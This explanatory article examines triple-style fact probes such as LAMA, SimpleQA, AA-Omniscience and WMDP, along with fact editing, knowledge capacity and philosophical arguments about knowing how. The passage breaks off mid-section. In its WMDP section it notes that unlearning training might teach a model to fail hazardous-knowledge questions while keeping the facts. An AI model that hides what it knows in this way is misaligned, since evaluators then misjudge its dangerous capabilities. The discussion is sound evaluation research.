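# Limits of Triple-Style Fact Probes for Measuring What Language Models Know

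## What a triple-style fact probe is and how it scores a model

A triple-style fact probe tests what a language model knows. The tester picks one isolated fact, such as Dante's birthplace, asks the model for it, and accepts one short answer. The tester repeats this for a few thousand facts, and the model's score is the share it answers correctly.

A language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict words, either the next word or one hidden somewhere in a sentence, depending on its design. Anything it learns about Dante, for example, is stored in its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Researchers can't look Dante up in those numbers as they could in an encyclopedia, so they have to query the model and see how it answers.

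People now rely on the scores to judge how far to trust a model on law or medicine, whether it holds knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, and whether a developer has removed that knowledge. How well a score supports these judgments depends on how the test produces it.

The word "triple" comes from databases. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (Safavi and Koutra, 2021) defines it formally. Given a set E of entities and a set R of relation types, a triple (s, r, o) is a member of E × R × E, made up of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, born in, Florence). Wikidata, the public database that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia, stores facts in this form, which makes it a convenient source of test questions.

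### One fact through the LAMA probe

LAMA, short for LAnguage Model Analysis, set the pattern for these tests. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues built it for *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) to find out whether a model could stand in for a database of facts. Under their blunt working definition, a model knows a fact "if it can successfully predict masked objects in cloze sentences" that express the fact. A cloze sentence is a sentence with a blank in it, and a "masked" object is one that the tester has blanked out.

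For the relation "place of birth", the paper uses a handwritten template, "[S] was born in [O]". In its running example, Dante fills the subject slot and the object is hidden, so the model receives "Dante was born in ___".

The network turns the sentence into vectors, or lists of numbers, one for each position, and recomputes them layer by layer. These internal vectors are its hidden states. For BERT, a 2018 model trained to fill in hidden words, LAMA takes the final layer's vector at the blank, h, and computes softmax(Wh + b). The matrix W and the vector b, which the model learned in training, convert h into a score for every word in the vocabulary. The softmax function then rescales those scores into probabilities that add up to one. The tester therefore gets a ranked list of every word BERT could have put in the blank, rather than a written answer.

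That list has to be the same length for every model, or the comparison is unfair. ELMo, another model in the study, had a vocabulary of about 800,000 entries against BERT's 30,000 or so, and it is harder to put Florence first among 800,000 candidates. Petroni and colleagues therefore let every model rank only the roughly 21,000 tokens that all their vocabularies shared. (A token is the unit in which a model handles text, either a whole word or a piece of one.)

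The fact scores 1 if Florence ranks first among the 21,000 words and 0 otherwise, even if it ranks second. This measure is called precision at one, or P@1. The looser P@k gives the point if the right word is anywhere in the top k. LAMA averages the points within each relation and then across relations, so a relation with few facts counts as much as one with a thousand.

A near miss shows how strict P@1 is. Given "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___", BERT-large, the larger of two versions of BERT, ranked Rome first and Florence second, giving each a probability of about one in six. The correct answer is Florence, so the model fails this item under P@1, though it would have passed under P@2.

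Petroni and colleagues deliberately kept the test narrow, with a single hand-written template for each relation. They found that for some relations, changing the wording raised or lowered the score on the same facts, so they regard the score as a lower bound on what a model knows. Each answer must be a single token, because longer answers require extra settings (how many candidate phrases to keep, how to allow for length) that would make the measurement less clear. This rule excluded two of the five relations in one of their sources, because most of the objects were several tokens long.

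LAMA always blanks out the object of a triple, so a model is tested on where Dante was born. It isn't tested on who was born in Florence, unless the database happens to hold the reverse relation as a separate triple, and it is never tested on how Dante and Florence are connected. The researchers didn't blank out relations because people can word the same relation in many ways, and they saw no clean way to decide which wording should count as right.

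The largest batch of facts came from Wikidata. Others came from Wikipedia biographies, from ConceptNet (a database of common-sense statements such as "birds have feathers"), and from reading-comprehension questions that the team rewrote by hand as fill-in-the-blank sentences. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, did best overall among the language models.

| Facts | Number of facts | Relations | BERT-large, precision at one |
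|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata, all | 34,039 | 41 | 32.3% |
| Wikidata, one-to-one relations | 937 | 2 | 74.5% |
| Wikidata, many-to-one relations | 20,006 | 23 | 34.2% |
| Wikidata, many-to-many relations | 13,096 | 16 | 24.3% |
| Wikipedia biographies | 5,527 | 3 | 10.5% |
| ConceptNet | 11,458 | 16 | 19.2% |
| Rewritten questions | 305 | – | 17.4% |

BERT-large's 32.3% on Wikidata facts became the headline result, though always guessing a relation's most common object would have scored 22.0%. The result looked impressive in 2019 because a system built to extract facts from text, with generous help in matching names, scored only 33.8% on the same facts. The right word was among BERT-large's top ten guesses for about 60% of the facts.

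The scores behind that average vary widely. BERT-large scored 74.5% on one-to-one relations such as "capital of", where each subject has one object and each object has one subject, though that figure comes from two relations and fewer than a thousand facts. In a many-to-many relation, both sides have several partners. Kenya, for example, has diplomatic relations with Uganda and many other countries, each of which has many partners of its own. Before ranking, LAMA removes the other objects that its data list as correct, so that a model shouldn't lose the point for ranking a different true answer first. BERT-large still scored only 24.3% on these relations. It scored 16.1% on place of birth, the relation in the Dante example, and 1.4% on date of birth.

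All of these numbers describe a small model from 2018 and don't indicate what models know in 2026, but the form of the test has remained much more relevant.

### The same fact as a question

Chat models answer questions, so a tester can now ask for a fact directly. *Give Me the Facts!* (Youssef, Koraş and colleagues, 2023), a survey of these methods, presents the Dante fact both as a sentence with a blank and as the question "Where was Dante born?" The expected answer is Florence either way. Researchers also still build cloze tests. *MALAMUTE* (Shaier, Baker and colleagues, 2024) counts more than 80 cloze datasets and adds a new one drawn from university textbooks.

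Early models often needed fine-tuning before they could answer questions. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples after it has learned from general text. Youssef and colleagues point out that these examples may overlap with the test, making it hard to tell what the model knew before fine-tuning.

OpenAI's SimpleQA is probably the best-known question set of this type. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced it with 4,326 questions that call for short answers, because a long answer can contain dozens of claims to check. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the set to 1,000 by removing duplicates and questions with doubtful answers. The original had 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. One surviving question asks for the date of birth of the Algerian artist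 Mohammed Racim. The fact can be written as the triple (Mohammed Racim, born on, 24 June 1896), and only the wording and the grading differ from LAMA. A second language model reads the reply and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted.

The third mark matters because models differ widely in how often they decline to answer. The research group Epoch AI, which publishes its own runs of the test on its *SimpleQA Verified* page, changed its method in August 2026. Before then, it gave models only the questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of them while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. The scores therefore mixed up what a model knew with how willing it was to guess. Epoch AI now tells every model that there is no penalty for a wrong guess, and reports the share of correct answers.

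AA-Omniscience, also in use in 2026, goes the other way and charges for wrong guesses. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, wrote 6,000 questions with the help of an automated question generator, on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Each requires a short, exact answer: a date, a name, a number, a place. The instructions tell the model to abstain unless it is confident. With c correct answers, p partly correct, i incorrect and a abstentions, the score is

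100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

and so runs from −100 to 100. In 2025 the best accuracy on the set, counting only fully correct answers, was 39%. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, which dates from October 2026, has Claude Fable 5.2 at 79% accuracy and a score of 67, which works out at about 12% of questions answered wrongly. The new version also dropped questions that had become too easy, so the gain doesn't come from a softer test.

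A multiple-choice item also tests one fact with one short answer, but the tester lists options, such as Rome, Florence, Naples and Milan, and the model picks a letter. Shaier and colleagues consider this much easier because there are few options and some models favour particular letters regardless of the question.

Developers use such items in dangerous-capability assessments, which test whether a model could seriously help someone attempting grave harm. One set they use is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Inspect Evals' *WMDP* page, part of a public library of model tests, describes it as a proxy measurement of hazardous knowledge. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists 91% on the biology questions, against a human baseline of 61%. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, for a later model, lists 90.0%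 on the same subject, among the results that the company compares with its safety thresholds.

WMDP is also used to check unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, some chosen piece of knowledge. The Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, which introduced both the test and an unlearning method, sets the goal of removing the hazardous knowledge while keeping the model's general abilities.

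A multiple-choice test isn't necessarily triple-style. The Grok 4.20 results include WMDP, but also multiple-choice questions on why a laboratory procedure failed and others that require several steps of reasoning about genetic cloning. Answering either kind requires more than a single triple contains.

### Procedural, conditional and compositional knowledge

A person can know the triple (mayonnaise, contains, egg yolk) and still fail to make mayonnaise. Making it also requires procedural knowledge, which covers the steps, their order, and what to do when one fails. The cook whisks the yolk first, then adds the oil very slowly. If the mixture splits, the cook starts again with a fresh yolk and beats the failed batch into it.

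Psychologists have long distinguished knowing that something is so from knowing how to do something. *InvestPhilBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about investment, takes this distinction from John Anderson's 1983 work. Anderson described know-how as if-then rules, each tying a condition to an action. The modelling scheme behind *Constructing Evaluation Datasets for Procedural Reasoning* (2026) adds purpose, so that a description of a skill includes its goal and the conditions under which the attempt has succeeded or failed. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) uses a looser definition from education research, taken from a 2001 taxonomy by Krathwohl and a different Anderson. It defines procedural knowledge as whatever helps a person do something specific to a subject, including techniques and methods of inquiry.

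These definitions don't settle how to test for what they define. *The Digital Cybersecurity Expert* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) sorts 345 topics by the kind of mastery they require. HTTP status codes, which web servers use to report the result of a request, require only memory. Another 88 topics, including the network traffic inspection program Wireshark, are classed as procedural because they require hands-on practice. Yet the questions on all 345 topics are multiple-choice, with one right option and three wrong ones, so a model gives only one short answer even when the question is labeled "procedural".

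Conditional knowledge is knowing what holds, or what to do, only when stated conditions are met. Water boils at 100 °C at sea-level pressure but at a lower temperature high on a mountain, where an egg takes longer to boil. The triple (water, boils at, 100 °C) has no slot for the pressure, and one textbook sentence in MALAMUTE also gives the figure without mentioning pressure.

Test-writers mostly avoid conditional answers by fixing the conditions in advance. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) admits a fact to its closed-book test only if the fact never changes, like the capital of France, or if the question names the date, as in asking who was US president in 1995. Jackson and colleagues likewise turned a vague question about a contract-law case into one about a 2020 Privy Council case. This is sensible if the aim is a single correct answer, but it leaves untested whether the model can detect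 that an answer depends on a condition. A few datasets let the condition vary. Youssef and colleagues list TempLAMA, for facts that change over time, and SituatedQA, for facts that depend on time or place.

Compositional knowledge is the ability to reach an answer that follows from several known facts together. For example, SimpleQA Verified includes a question about the age gap between the painter George Frederic Watts and his first wife, Ellen Terry, which is 30 years. A model can subtract one birth date from the other, or it may have seen the age gap stated in a biography, in which case the question is an ordinary triple. Haas and colleagues classify 7.3% of their questions as needing more than one step.

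BERT had to fill in the blank in a single pass through the network. Many current models can write out intermediate steps, called thinking or chain of thought, before giving a final answer. This lets a model recall one birth date, then the other, and write out the subtraction.

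## The case for measuring knowledge one fact at a time

Single facts are easier to score consistently than explanations. If two models explain how to make mayonnaise, one may give better proportions while the other includes what to do when the mixture splits. To decide which model knows more, a tester has to weigh one omission against the other, and a second tester may weigh them differently. But if the question is where Dante was born, a program can mark Florence right and Rome wrong, using the same rule for any number of models.

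Automatic scoring matters most when a test has to cover many topics. The Center for AI Safety built WMDP partly because developers' own tests for dangerous capabilities were private, manual and tied to a few specific scenarios, so a model could do badly on them and still be dangerous in a way they didn't test. A four-option question needs no expert marker, because a program takes whichever of A, B, C and D the model scores highest as its answer. Nearly all the expense is in writing the questions, which cost more than $200,000 for WMDP.

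Experimenters gain even more control if they invent the facts. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) point out that scores on real facts are hard to interpret. LLaMA-70B scored 63.6% on world-knowledge questions and LLaMA-7B scored 48.9%, but it doesn't follow that a model with ten times as many parameters holds only 1.3 times as much knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people, so they knew every fact in the training data and how often it appeared.

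Triples appeal to researchers who edit facts inside models for similar reasons. According to *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026), a triple gives them a clear thing to change, a target output and established ways to measure success. Defenders also have some evidence that models store knowledge in something like triples, though that is a separate question from whether triples are convenient.

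### A better question can only reveal more

The obvious objection to LAMA is that the score depends on the template. Petroni and colleagues respond with an analogy to ordinary databases. If a database stores employment under the name "works-For", a query for "is-working-for" returns nothing, so the database scores zero even though it holds all the facts. People who test databases avoid this by using the right name. A language model has no official name for a relation, so the tester may choose a poor template, and the score then understates what the model knows.

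If we count a model as knowing a fact when at least one fair wording of the question produces the right answer, then the facts it gets right under any single fair wording are a subset of the facts it knows. Trying more wordings can only add to that subset.

*How to Query Language Models?* (Adolphs, Dhuliawala and Hofmann, 2021) put ten solved examples of the same relation before each LAMA question, and BERT-large's score on the Wikidata facts rose from 32.5% to 44.8%. The relation that improved most was religious affiliation, where the template read "[S] is affiliated with the [O] religion". The adjective "Islamic" fits that sentence, but the answer key had the noun "Islam", so the model had been losing points for using the adjective.

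Some of the gain is less impressive because the added examples can contain the answer. For "Rodmarton is a ___", where Rodmarton is a village in England, BERT-large's top prediction was "farmer". With "Nantmor is a village" placed in front, it predicted "village" with a probability of 75.5%. With an unrelated example about an airport instead, "village" came second at 14.7%, just behind "town". BERT-base, the smaller model, also gained more from similar examples overall. On many-to-one relations, ten random examples raised its score from 32.4% to 37.9%, while ten examples with similar subjects raised it to 41.7%.

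On the Wikipedia biographies, adding random examples lowered BERT-large's score from 10.5% to 7.4%. That alone doesn't hurt the lower-bound argument, which concerns only the best wording. But Adolphs and colleagues suspect that BERT had been guessing birthplaces from how people's names sound, and that the examples disrupted the guessing. If so, some of the original correct answers didn't reflect knowledge of the person, and the score is a lower bound only if correct answers come from knowing the fact.

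### Where a model keeps a fact

If networks store facts separately, testing facts one at a time matches how they are stored. The best-known evidence that they do comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Each layer of the models they studied has an attention module, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward module, which processes each position on its own. The researchers investigated which of these modules matter when a model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle".

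Their method, causal tracing, runs the sentence through the model three times. The first run is normal, and the researchers save all the hidden states. In the second, they add random noise to the words "The Space Needle", which usually stops the model from predicting "Seattle". In the third, they keep the noise but restore one saved hidden state. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that state was carrying information about the fact.

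Across 1,000 statements, noise lowered the probability that GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) assigned to the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Feed-forward modules in the middle layers accounted for most of the effect at that token.

Meng and colleagues then tried to rewrite facts at that spot, with a method they named ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats one matrix W in a feed-forward module as a lookup table. A vector k stands for the subject, and Wk gives a vector v that leads the model to the object. To install a new object, they work out the vector v\* that would produce it and change the matrix to

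Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

k\* is the subject's vector. C summarises the vectors of other text so that the formula changes other entries as little as possible. Λ is proportional to v\* − Wk\*, the gap between what the table should return and what it returns now.

They tested this on 7,500 false statements, such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". After the edit, GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer to the old one almost every time, and in 96.4% of cases when they reworded the question. For similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, it preferred the true answer 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before the edit. The edited model described Curie as the inventor of the first vaccine, but still gave Robert Millikan's field as physics. Changing the model's answers about the Space Needle didn't change its answers about Seattle's landmarks, so changing both took two edits. These results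 make the model look much like a store of one-way triples.

Later evidence has weakened this work's claims about where facts are stored. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly, and compared where tracing located each fact with where an edit succeeded. The two should match if edits work by overwriting the stored fact, but they didn't. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised that only to 94.8%. ROME worked well in nearly every layer they tried, including layers where tracing found little. A successful edit in a layer is therefore poor evidence that the fact was stored there.

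*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) offers an explanation. It used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, which are much closer to current models than GPT-2. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", Hochman and colleagues sent the representation of Merkel through only a few chosen layers and filled the layers in between with activations from the same sentence about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it hadn't needed the skipped layers. Most facts required several layers, often non-adjacent, and most had at least one backup route through different layers. They suggest that an edit succeeds by interfering with a step the computation needs, regardless of where the information is stored.

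*Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduces the original tracing results on Gemma-2-2B, a more recent small model. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) describes facts as stored in a "distributed but partially localizable form", which seems a fair summary of the field's current understanding.

None of this rules out the triple as a unit of knowledge. Researchers may be able to edit a fact individually even if it is spread over many layers, though with side effects on other knowledge. But nearly all of these experiments start by choosing a triple, so they were unlikely to find any other unit. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* leaves open whether the patterns are general or specific to fact editing. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) begins to trace rules instead of facts, and questions whether one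 local edit is enough to change a rule.

### How many facts fit

The other mechanical argument concerns how much a model can store. Allen-Zhu and Li define a piece of knowledge as a name, an attribute and a value, such as (Anya Forger, birthday, 10/2/1996), which is a triple. Because they drew the values at random, they could calculate exactly how much information each biography contained. Picking one of 200 birth cities takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. A birth date takes about 16 bits, and a whole biography, excluding the person's name, takes about 48. They then used a trained model's accuracy to calculate the least information its parameters must hold.

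Models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, over a wide range of model sizes and shapes, when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. With 100 appearances, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. At 2 bits, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which by the paper's estimate is more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain. Real training data is less clean, and when seven-eighths of the training text was junk, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20 with 100 appearances of each.

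The number of facts a model can hold behaves like a measurable quantity that grows in step with the model's size, which is encouraging for defenders of fact probes. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses this relationship to estimate, from factual questions, the size of models whose developers have not disclosed it.

The exact constant is less settled. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) notes both estimates and fits a formula for the smallest network that can memorise a given amount of information perfectly, but doesn't add its own estimate of the constant.

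Morris and colleagues measured capacity with random data, which has no subjects, relations or objects in it. A network can evidently fill up with material that isn't made of triples, so these estimates tell us how much fits and very little about the form in which a model keeps it. They also complicate the story about feed-forward modules, since Allen-Zhu and Li found that models built without any came close to the same 2 bits. (A model that does have such modules may still use them for facts.)

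### From a low score to missing knowledge

WMDP relies on a different argument for testing single facts, that dangerous knowledge has parts and a model without the parts can't have the whole. The Center for AI Safety wanted its test to be public, but questions about how to make weapons would have helped people trying to make them, so the question-writers asked instead about precursors (research that comes before the dangerous work), neighbours (topics close to the sensitive ones) and components. For instance, a cyberweapon needs a payload, a trigger and a way to spread, and a question can cover just one of these.

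Descriptions of WMDP give different sizes because the benchmark was revised soon after its launch. The Center for AI Safety launched it in March 2024 with 4,157 questions and an unlearning method called CUT. According to project notes reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, an update that April removed some cybersecurity questions that were too long and some biology questions that had too little potential for misuse, and replaced CUT with a simpler version called RMU. WMDP now has 3,668 questions (1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry), and the Center for AI Safety's published paper reports this count and uses RMU.

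The paper holds that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Giving serious help with such a weapon takes specialised knowledge.
2. A model with that knowledge would very probably know the precursors, neighbours and components as well.
3. A model that knew those would answer many of the questions correctly.
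4. So a model that scores near 25%, which is what guessing gets, probably can't give serious help.

The argument doesn't work in reverse. The paper says that a high-scoring model isn't necessarily unsafe, since it may still be unable to put the pieces together in the right order.

One objection is that equipment and materials, rather than knowledge, hold most people back. The Center for AI Safety replies that laboratory automation and outsourcing may loosen those limits, that some knowledge helps people get around them, and that knowing about worse weapons raises the potential harm in any case. It also says the biology questions cover some tacit knowledge, such as how to troubleshoot an experiment.

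The paper includes one direct test of the link between WMDP and more hazardous knowledge. The team tested Zephyr-7B, a small open model, before and after unlearning on 122 biology questions it had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Unlearning cut the model's accuracy on the public biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, and its accuracy on the withheld questions was similar both before and after. This supports step 2 reasonably well, at least for facts somewhat more sensitive than the published ones. The paper goes further and cites the result as showing that low scorers are "less capable for malicious use". But the withheld questions came from the same writing process and were also multiple choice, and nobody asked the model to help with a task.

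Step 1 assumes that the knowledge has to be in the model's parameters and that a short question can test for it. But a model with web search could look up a missing component, and a model might be useful mainly for its advice on what to do when a procedure fails, which a short question may not test.

Step 3 is in tension with the lower-bound argument. Petroni and colleagues defend fact probes by saying that a wrong answer may come from a flaw in the question, but Step 3 requires that wrong answers on WMDP mean the model lacks the knowledge. Both can be true only if the WMDP questions are good enough that a model that knows the facts rarely fails them. Shortcuts pose little threat to this step because they raise scores, and the step infers missing knowledge from low scores.

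In practice, the inference now applies only to weak models and to models from which a developer has tried to remove or withhold the knowledge. The strongest models score too high. GPT-4 already got 82.2% on the biology questions in 2024, and xAI's recent Grok models get about 90%. Step 3 is weakest for models whose knowledge a developer has tried to remove, because training that lowers a score might teach a model to fail the questions without removing the facts. The Center for AI Safety raised this possibility itself, and searched the hidden states of its unlearned models for the missing answers.

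## The case that single facts are the wrong unit

According to the argument for WMDP, a model that lacks the parts of some dangerous knowledge can't have the whole. Critics of fact probes can accept that, but they worry about a model that has all the parts and still can't do the task, because it would get full marks on a fact probe. Philosophers were arguing about people who know all the relevant facts but can't do the task long before language models existed.

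### Knowing that and knowing how

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1946) asked which truths a clever chess player knows that a stupid one doesn't. Suppose the clever player passes on every rule and tactical maxim he can think of, and the stupid player learns to recite them all. The stupid player may still play badly, because he doesn't notice that a maxim fits the position, or notices but doesn't see how to apply it.

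Ryle concluded that no accumulation of facts amounts to knowing how. Suppose someone knows the maxims for a task but doesn't know when to use them. Another fact, about when to use them, wouldn't be enough, because he could apply that fact cleverly or stupidly too. By the same reasoning he would need yet another fact about how to apply it, and so on without end. Ryle illustrated this regress with a puzzle from Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands the premises and the conclusion of an argument but can't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. He adds this to his list of premises and still can't see it. More premises of the same sort won't help, because he lacks the ability to move from premises to a conclusion.

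Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended the opposite view in 2001. Part of their case comes from grammar, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* illustrates with two examples. Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper if she knows a fact that answers the question of where to find one. "Mary knows how to make pasta" has the same form, so it should be true if Mary knows a fact that answers the question of how she could make pasta. Rusu's *Practical Modes of Presentation* (2025) summarizes the view as holding that a person knows how to do something if, for some relevant way w, they know that w is a way for them to do it.

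Philosophers on this side answer the regress by saying that people can use a fact without first considering it. Someone leaving a room turns the knob and pushes the door without reflecting that this is how the door opens. That seems a fair answer, but it doesn't deal with the chess player, or with a learner whose swimming instructor points at a swimmer and says "that is a way you could swim too". The learner now knows a true fact about a way to swim but still can't swim.

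Stanley and Williamson propose that the learner must know the fact under a "practical mode of presentation", which means, roughly, grasping it the way someone who can act on it does. The philosopher Carlotta Pavese has compared this to a computer program, which breaks a task into steps small enough for the machine to carry out. But Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that such modes can't solve the problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* suggests that the regress comes back, since we can still ask whether the person has grasped the fact in the right mode.

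Even if Stanley and Williamson are right that knowing how to do something is knowing a fact, their view does little to support fact probes. On their account, a cook who knows how to make mayonnaise knows that w is a way to make it, where w is the whole method. A question about egg yolk tests only a small part of w, and a correct answer doesn't show that the model could use even that part.

Ryle's argument also fits language models imperfectly. He contrasts reciting with doing, but a chat model can act only by writing. He allows that a man might know the general truths about cooking well enough to teach it and still cook badly. If the worry is that a model could help somebody make something dangerous, the ability to teach is enough to justify it. The chess player's problem still applies, because a model might recite a maxim on request but fail to mention it when a user describes a situation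 that calls for it.

### Rules in place of facts

*Acquisition of Cognitive Skill* (Anderson, 1982) describes a mechanism for this distinction. In its model of the mind, facts sit in one store and skills consist of if-then rules called "productions". Adding up columns of numbers takes 12 of these rules.

Adding 614 + 438 + 683 by hand requires rules as well as facts. One rule starts at the rightmost column and sets a running total to zero. Others add the digits one at a time, so the total goes from 4 to 12 to 15. Another applies only if the column has no digits left and the total has two digits; it writes down the 5 and carries the 1. The fact that 4 + 8 = 12 is used only when a rule requires it. A tester could therefore ask a child for every sum of two single digits without finding out whether the child can carry.

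Rules also handle exceptions. In Anderson's example, a general rule forms plurals by adding "s", and a narrower rule gives "men" for "man". When both apply, the speaker uses the narrower one if they have practised it enough to retrieve it in time.

The rest of Anderson's theory offers some support for fact probes. Anderson holds that learners start with only facts about a skill, which they interpret slowly using general-purpose rules, and that practice then turns the facts into specific rules. A model that writes out its thinking might work similarly, recalling facts about a task and interpreting them as it goes. If so, a model with good general rules and all the relevant facts could perform a skill it had never practised.

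Anderson does not object to measuring knowledge in small pieces either. Anderson (1996), in *ACT*, estimates that about 500 rules underlie the ability to write recursive programs (programs that call themselves on smaller versions of a problem), and his teaching software tracked how students learned such rules one by one. He holds that the whole is "no more than the sum of its parts", though he adds that a person must also bring the right part to mind at the right time. He would object to a triple-style probe because it counts only facts and leaves out rules.

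### What it takes to know a plain fact

Ryle thought that even knowing a fact takes some know-how. Suppose a man can recite a list of road distances that includes Oxford to Henley. Someone tells him how far Nettlebed is from Henley, but he can't work out how far Nettlebed is from Oxford. Ryle says we would deny that he still knows the distance from Oxford to Henley, because he can recite it but can't use it.

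Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, turn a similar thought into a test for language models. They compare five philosophical definitions of knowledge and find that most probing work, LAMA included, loosely relies on one of two. The first is true belief. A model that puts Florence in the blank supposedly believes that Dante was born there, and since he was, it knows it. But the philosopher behind this definition, Crispin Sartwell, requires beliefs to hang together, and Fierro and colleagues spell that out. A model knows a proposition p only if p is true and

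1. the model believes p, in the sense of being much more confident in it than in the alternatives;
2. it believes every q that follows from p;
3. it believes nothing that implies p is false.

A LAMA item tests only the first of the three conditions. Fierro and colleagues tested all three on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model, using the fact that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur. It also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't, which together imply that platypuses aren't mammals. By this definition, the model doesn't know that platypuses are mammals.

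That verdict seems harsh. Plenty of people who know what a platypus is would answer "no" if asked whether mammals lay eggs, because they take the question to be about mammals in general. And nobody could fully meet the second condition, since any proposition has endless consequences. The other definition used in probing work, from J. L. Austin, requires only that believing p should probably lead to correct beliefs about relevant matters. Llama-3 meets this requirement, because "mammals don't lay eggs" is nearly always right. The tester then has to decide which consequences are relevant.

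Fierro and colleagues also notice a double standard in research on editing facts. Researchers usually accept one correct completion as proof that the model knew the old fact, but they check rewordings before accepting that it has learned the new one.

Their survey of 105 people, about half philosophers and a third computer scientists, found little agreement on whether language models know anything. Among the philosophers, 54% said that current models don't and 11% said they do. Among the computer scientists, 31% said they don't and 34% said they do. The definition both groups liked best requires a belief to come from aiming at the truth and not from luck, and Fierro and colleagues consider it an open question how to test a model for that. All five definitions concern knowing that something is so, and knowing how to do something is covered only in a footnote.

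### Rescuing dough that will not rise

A kitchen problem shows what the footnote leaves out. A baker has left bread dough to rise for an hour and a half, and it hasn't moved. The relevant knowledge looks easy to write as triples:

- (yeast, produces, carbon dioxide)
- (carbon dioxide, raises, dough)
- (warmth, speeds up, yeast)
- (heat, kills, yeast)
- (live yeast, foams in, warm sugared water)
- (sugar, feeds, yeast)
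- (sugar, slows, yeast)

Each of these facts would make a good cloze item, but a model could get all seven right and still not be able to help the baker. Two pairs seem to conflict without the quantities. Yeast does well in water at about 40 °C but dies at about 60 °C, and a pinch of sugar feeds it while the amount in a sweet bun dough slows it down.

The order of the steps is missing too. The baker should test the yeast before kneading more into the dough, because adding more won't help if the yeast is dead. To test it, the baker stirs a spoonful from the same packet into warm water with a pinch of sugar and waits ten minutes for foam.

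Diagnosis is the hardest part to recover from the triples. They run from cause to effect, but the baker starts with an effect, flat dough, that has several possible causes. The foam test can also mislead. If the baker used very hot milk, it may have killed the yeast in the dough while the yeast still in the packet is healthy. A good adviser would ask about the milk even though the baker hasn't mentioned it.

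Suppose the right first move depends on four yes-or-no conditions: whether the packet yeast foams, whether the liquid was too hot, whether the kitchen is cold, and whether the dough is rich in sugar. Each condition doubles the number of cases, so four give 16. In general, k conditions give up to 2^k cases, which is 1,024 for ten and more than a million for twenty. If the right action could be different in every case, a list of separate facts would soon become too long to write out.

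In practice many cases call for the same action. Five rules, which the baker tries from the top, cover all 16:

| What the baker finds | First move | Cases covered |
|---|---|---|
| Packet yeast doesn't foam | Knead in yeast from a new packet | 8 |
| It foams, but the liquid was too hot | Knead in more from the same packet | 4 |
| It foams, the liquid was fine, the kitchen is cold | Move the dough somewhere warm | 2 |
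| As above, but the kitchen is warm and the dough is sweet | Wait longer | 1 |
| As above, but the dough is plain | Look for another cause, such as too much salt | 1 |

So 2^k is a maximum, and critics overstate their case if they treat it as the usual number. Some cases do reach it, such as a stairwell light with a switch on each of k floors. Flipping any switch turns the light on or off, so nobody can work out whether it is on without knowing the positions of all k switches.

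The table also suggests why a rule may be a better unit than a fact. Someone who knows the five rules can handle all 16 situations, including combinations they have never met, while someone who has memorised the right move for 12 of them has no answer for the other four. A test that samples a few situations might not distinguish these two people, and a test made from the seven triples doesn't measure the difference.

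### Facts with qualifiers

Defenders can reply that a fact may have more than three parts. An n-ary fact relates n things at once, as in boils(water, 100 °C, 1 atmosphere). A hyper-relational fact keeps the triple and attaches qualifiers to it:

(s, r, o, {(q₁, v₁), …, (qₙ, vₙ)})

Each q names a qualifier and each v gives its value. Wikidata already stores facts this way. For example, it can attach the year 1903 to the statement that Marie Curie received the Nobel Prize in Physics. A tester can then state the qualifier's value in the question ("At a pressure of one atmosphere, water boils at ___") or leave that value blank for the model to fill in.

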